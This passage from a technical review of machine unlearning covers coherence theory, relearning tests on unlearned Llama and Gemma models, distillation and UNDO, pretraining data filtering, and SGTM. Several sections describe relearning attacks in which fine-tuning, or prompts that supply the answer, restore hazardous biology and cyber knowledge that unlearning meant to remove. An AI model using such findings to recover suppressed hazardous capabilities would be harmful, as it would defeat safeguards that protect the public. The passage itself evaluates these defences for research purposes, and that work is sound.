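where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, $a = 0.3$ and $h_F = 2$. If the retain loss curves just as sharply in that direction, the factor is 0.92, so the retained data pulls the model back. If the retain loss is flat there, the factor is 1.06, and the distance grows about 340-fold in 100 steps. A model therefore tends to resist unlearning when the two sets depend on the same directions.

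Random minibatches can push the model out even if the average pull is inwards. Whether they do depends on what Chang and Khanna call coherence, a measure of how far the losses on different examples curve in the same directions. For ten examples whose losses each curve equally in a single direction, it is 10 if they all share that direction and 1 if the directions are perpendicular. For unlearning, they calculate it over pairs of one retain and one forget example. They prove that the model will leave the old solution if

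$$\lambda \ge \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\eta\left((1-a)\,n_F\sqrt{\frac{n_R}{b}-1} + a\,n_R\sqrt{\frac{n_F}{b}-1}\right)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the sharpest curvature of a weighted mix of the two losses, $\sigma$ is the coherence, $n_R$ and $n_F$ are the sizes of the two sets, and $b$ is the minibatch size. With 50 examples in each set, minibatches of 10, $\eta = 0.5$ and $a = 0.1$, the threshold is about 1.4 for a coherence of 50 and 2.8 for a coherence of 100. Training is therefore sure to leave a solution with a curvature of 2 in the first case, but not in the second. If every minibatch contained the whole of both sets, the square roots would be zero and no curvature would be sharp enough, so training can leave a solution this way only because it is random.

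Chang and Khanna also use coherence to explain why gradient ascent on the forget set alone often stalls. In their equations, however, ascent alone is slow at first but never pulls the model back toward the old solution. For example, if the model's distance from that solution starts at 0.001 and grows by 1% per step, it takes about 700 steps to reach 1.

Their most surprising claim is that the more a model memorises, the more easily it forgets. They studied a small network trained on inputs that each combined a shared signal with random noise. When the signal is weak, the network has to memorise the noise. Random noise patterns with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so coherence is low and unlearning easily moves the model away from its old solution.

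The mathematical support for this is weaker than it looks. Coherence is a ratio, and Chang and Khanna estimate it by dividing an upper bound on the numerator by an upper bound on the denominator. This doesn't bound the ratio. Even that estimate at most doubles from the weakest signal to the strongest.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Chang and Khanna added noise to CIFAR-10 images, trained a classifier until it fitted all of them, and then unlearned 10% of the images. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. The standard deviations ranged from 1.3 to 2.3, so only the last figure stands out.

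A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean better unlearning, however. A classifier that gave each of the ten categories a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, so a model with a loss of 5.6 does far worse than guessing. A retrained model would probably do better. Chang and Khanna count leaving the old solution as success, but a model can leave it and still end up far from any retrained model.

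Their claim also seems to contradict Jagielski and colleagues, who found that difficult examples fade more slowly. But they measured loss, while Jagielski and colleagues measured the success of a privacy attack. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), models easily lose accuracy on memorised examples, but those examples remain more exposed to membership inference than typical ones. If Anna's photo is unusual, a rising loss on it is therefore poor evidence that its influence has gone.

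### Relearning after light updates

Recent relearning tests suggest that most updates of this kind leave much of the targeted knowledge in the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports on 11 unlearned versions of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. After modest retraining, accuracy on the targeted biology and cybersecurity questions rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a variant of it. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had left them poor at everything.

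The rise in accuracy after relearning can mislead even when the model still works. Suppose unlearning lowers one model's accuracy from 60% to 30% and another's from 60% to 45%, and relearning then brings both to 50%. The first regains 20 points and the second only 5, although both end up with the same amount of knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models that had forgotten equally well before relearning. Adding its method, MCU, to existing methods still lowered the accuracy reached after relearning, so part of the problem seems fixable.

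A method that scores well before relearning won't necessarily score well afterwards. In one comparison of eight methods on TOFU, an automated judge gave *BLADE* (2026) the best forgetting score, but both BLADE and a rival method, PDU, did worse after the researchers retrained them on the forget set for a single pass. *RepSelect* (2026) points out that neither TOFU nor MUSE includes a relearning test, so a method can do well on both benchmarks without ever being retrained on the forget set.

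Rounding the weights is another risk. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), rounding affected methods that remove particular content much more than methods that remove the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP.

For image classifiers, *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes methods, some with added noise, that produced models that were slow to relearn the forget set, even when it was 30% or 50% of the data. RURK, which needs about as much computation as other gradient-based methods, also slowed relearning on CIFAR-10, but its models relearned even more slowly than a retrained model.

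### Copying the model into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether making a model give the same answers as a retrained one is enough to remove residual knowledge. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero.

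When both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model, picked up Korean about as slowly as that model did. The results were similar when the skill to forget was multiplication and division. A model can therefore meet retrain equivalence on the tested text and still contain residual knowledge.

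A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is $w_1 w_2$, and the forgotten answer is 1. The original model has both weights at 1. To suppress the answer, training sets $w_2$ to 0 and leaves $w_1$ alone. A new model with $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0$ also outputs 0. With a squared loss, the gradient on $w_2$ is proportional to $w_1$. One relearning step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises the first model's output to 0.1 and the second's to only 0.001. The old $w_1$ doesn't affect the output while $w_2$ is 0, but it makes the output rise 100 times as much in the first relearning step.

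Lee and colleagues turned this into a remedy. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned model, a step called distillation. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit any part of the old weights that doesn't affect those outputs. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the new model resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as well as a model retrained on filtered data.

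The teacher model's faults also carry over to the new model. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a method that makes the model's answers on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The model distilled from RMU was also less resistant to relearning.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, which *RepSelect* puts on the order of pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, a method they call UNDO. It sets the starting weights to

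$$\theta' = (1-c)\,\theta + c\,\beta N$$

where $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $c$ sets how much of the old model to wipe out. With $c = 0.6$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise is added. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $c$ gives more resistance to relearning but needs a longer repair. A value of 0.2 already helped with Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

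At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. SAM and RepNoise, two methods designed to resist relearning that use less computation, became much less effective as the relearning attack got stronger.

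The results on a real model were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with $c = 0.25$ to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

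Distillation could also pass on some of the information it is meant to remove. Behrens and Zdeborová's student models recovered memorised examples from a teacher's exact probabilities, and Lee and colleagues also trained their student models on exact probabilities. Lee and colleagues' experiments removed a language, a skill and a field of knowledge, so they don't show whether traces of a single record like Anna's photo would survive.

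### Keeping the data out

Filtering removes unwanted data before training starts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a looser version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

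O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. This is still a small attack in absolute terms, since each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They argue that collecting good training text would be the harder part for an attacker.

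Another of their tests is even more informative about residual knowledge because it includes a comparison with models never trained on the dangerous text, which most tests of pretraining knowledge lack. They applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous text, to an unfiltered model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly brought the biology knowledge back, but the same training didn't improve the filtered models. So the articles can't have taught the missing facts, and the knowledge must still have been in the unfiltered model's weights.

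A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with a prompt containing the answer.

Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. One way to lose less harmless text is to remove single tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The resulting model, with 1.8 billion weights, had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of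 filtering were more effective in larger models, and Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as resistant to relearning as a leading unlearning method.

Filtering training data works for topics that a developer knows in advance to be unwanted, but most people who will ask for deletion haven't done so when training starts. If Anna asks for her photo to be removed from a finished model, filtering it out of the dataset won't change the model unless the developer then retrains it.

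### Comparing the remedies

No published test seems to cover all of these remedies. The closest is by Shilov and colleagues, who compare filtering, RMU and their own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM reserves a few parts of the network for the unwanted topic. Documents labelled as being about that topic can change only those parts, which the developer sets to zero after training.

SGTM handles documents that the labels miss better than filtering does, because those documents still mostly change the reserved parts of the model. In one test, developers trained a model on 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish, the language it was meant to forget. After they zeroed the reserved parts, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about a million tokens.

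For the main comparison, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then measured how many tokens of biology text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
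| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to do equally well on other subjects. The models tested were tiny by current standards, and the comparison didn't include distillation or further training on retained data.

The next table combines these results with the others. The relearning results come from different models and attacks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Sharded training and certified noise offer guarantees that most of these remedies lack.

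| Remedy | Access needed | Compute | Guarantee | Resistance to relearning | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on retained data | Model and retain set | Low | None | Low, and often little is forgotten | Usually small |
| Pushing away from the forget set | Model and forget set, usually some retained data | Low | None | Mostly low | From slight to complete collapse |
| UNDO | Model, a few labelled examples and unlabelled training data | Up to 60–80% of retraining in small tests | None | Rises with the damage done before repair | 4.88% on MMLU in one test |
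| Distillation into new weights | Same as UNDO | About as much as pretraining | None | High, sometimes close to a retrained model | Depends on the teacher |
| SGTM | Labels for part of the data before training | About 5% more than ordinary training | None | As high as strict filtering in a small test | Slight |
| Filtering | All the data before training | Full training plus under 1% | Exact for the documents removed | High | None measured on unrelated tasks |
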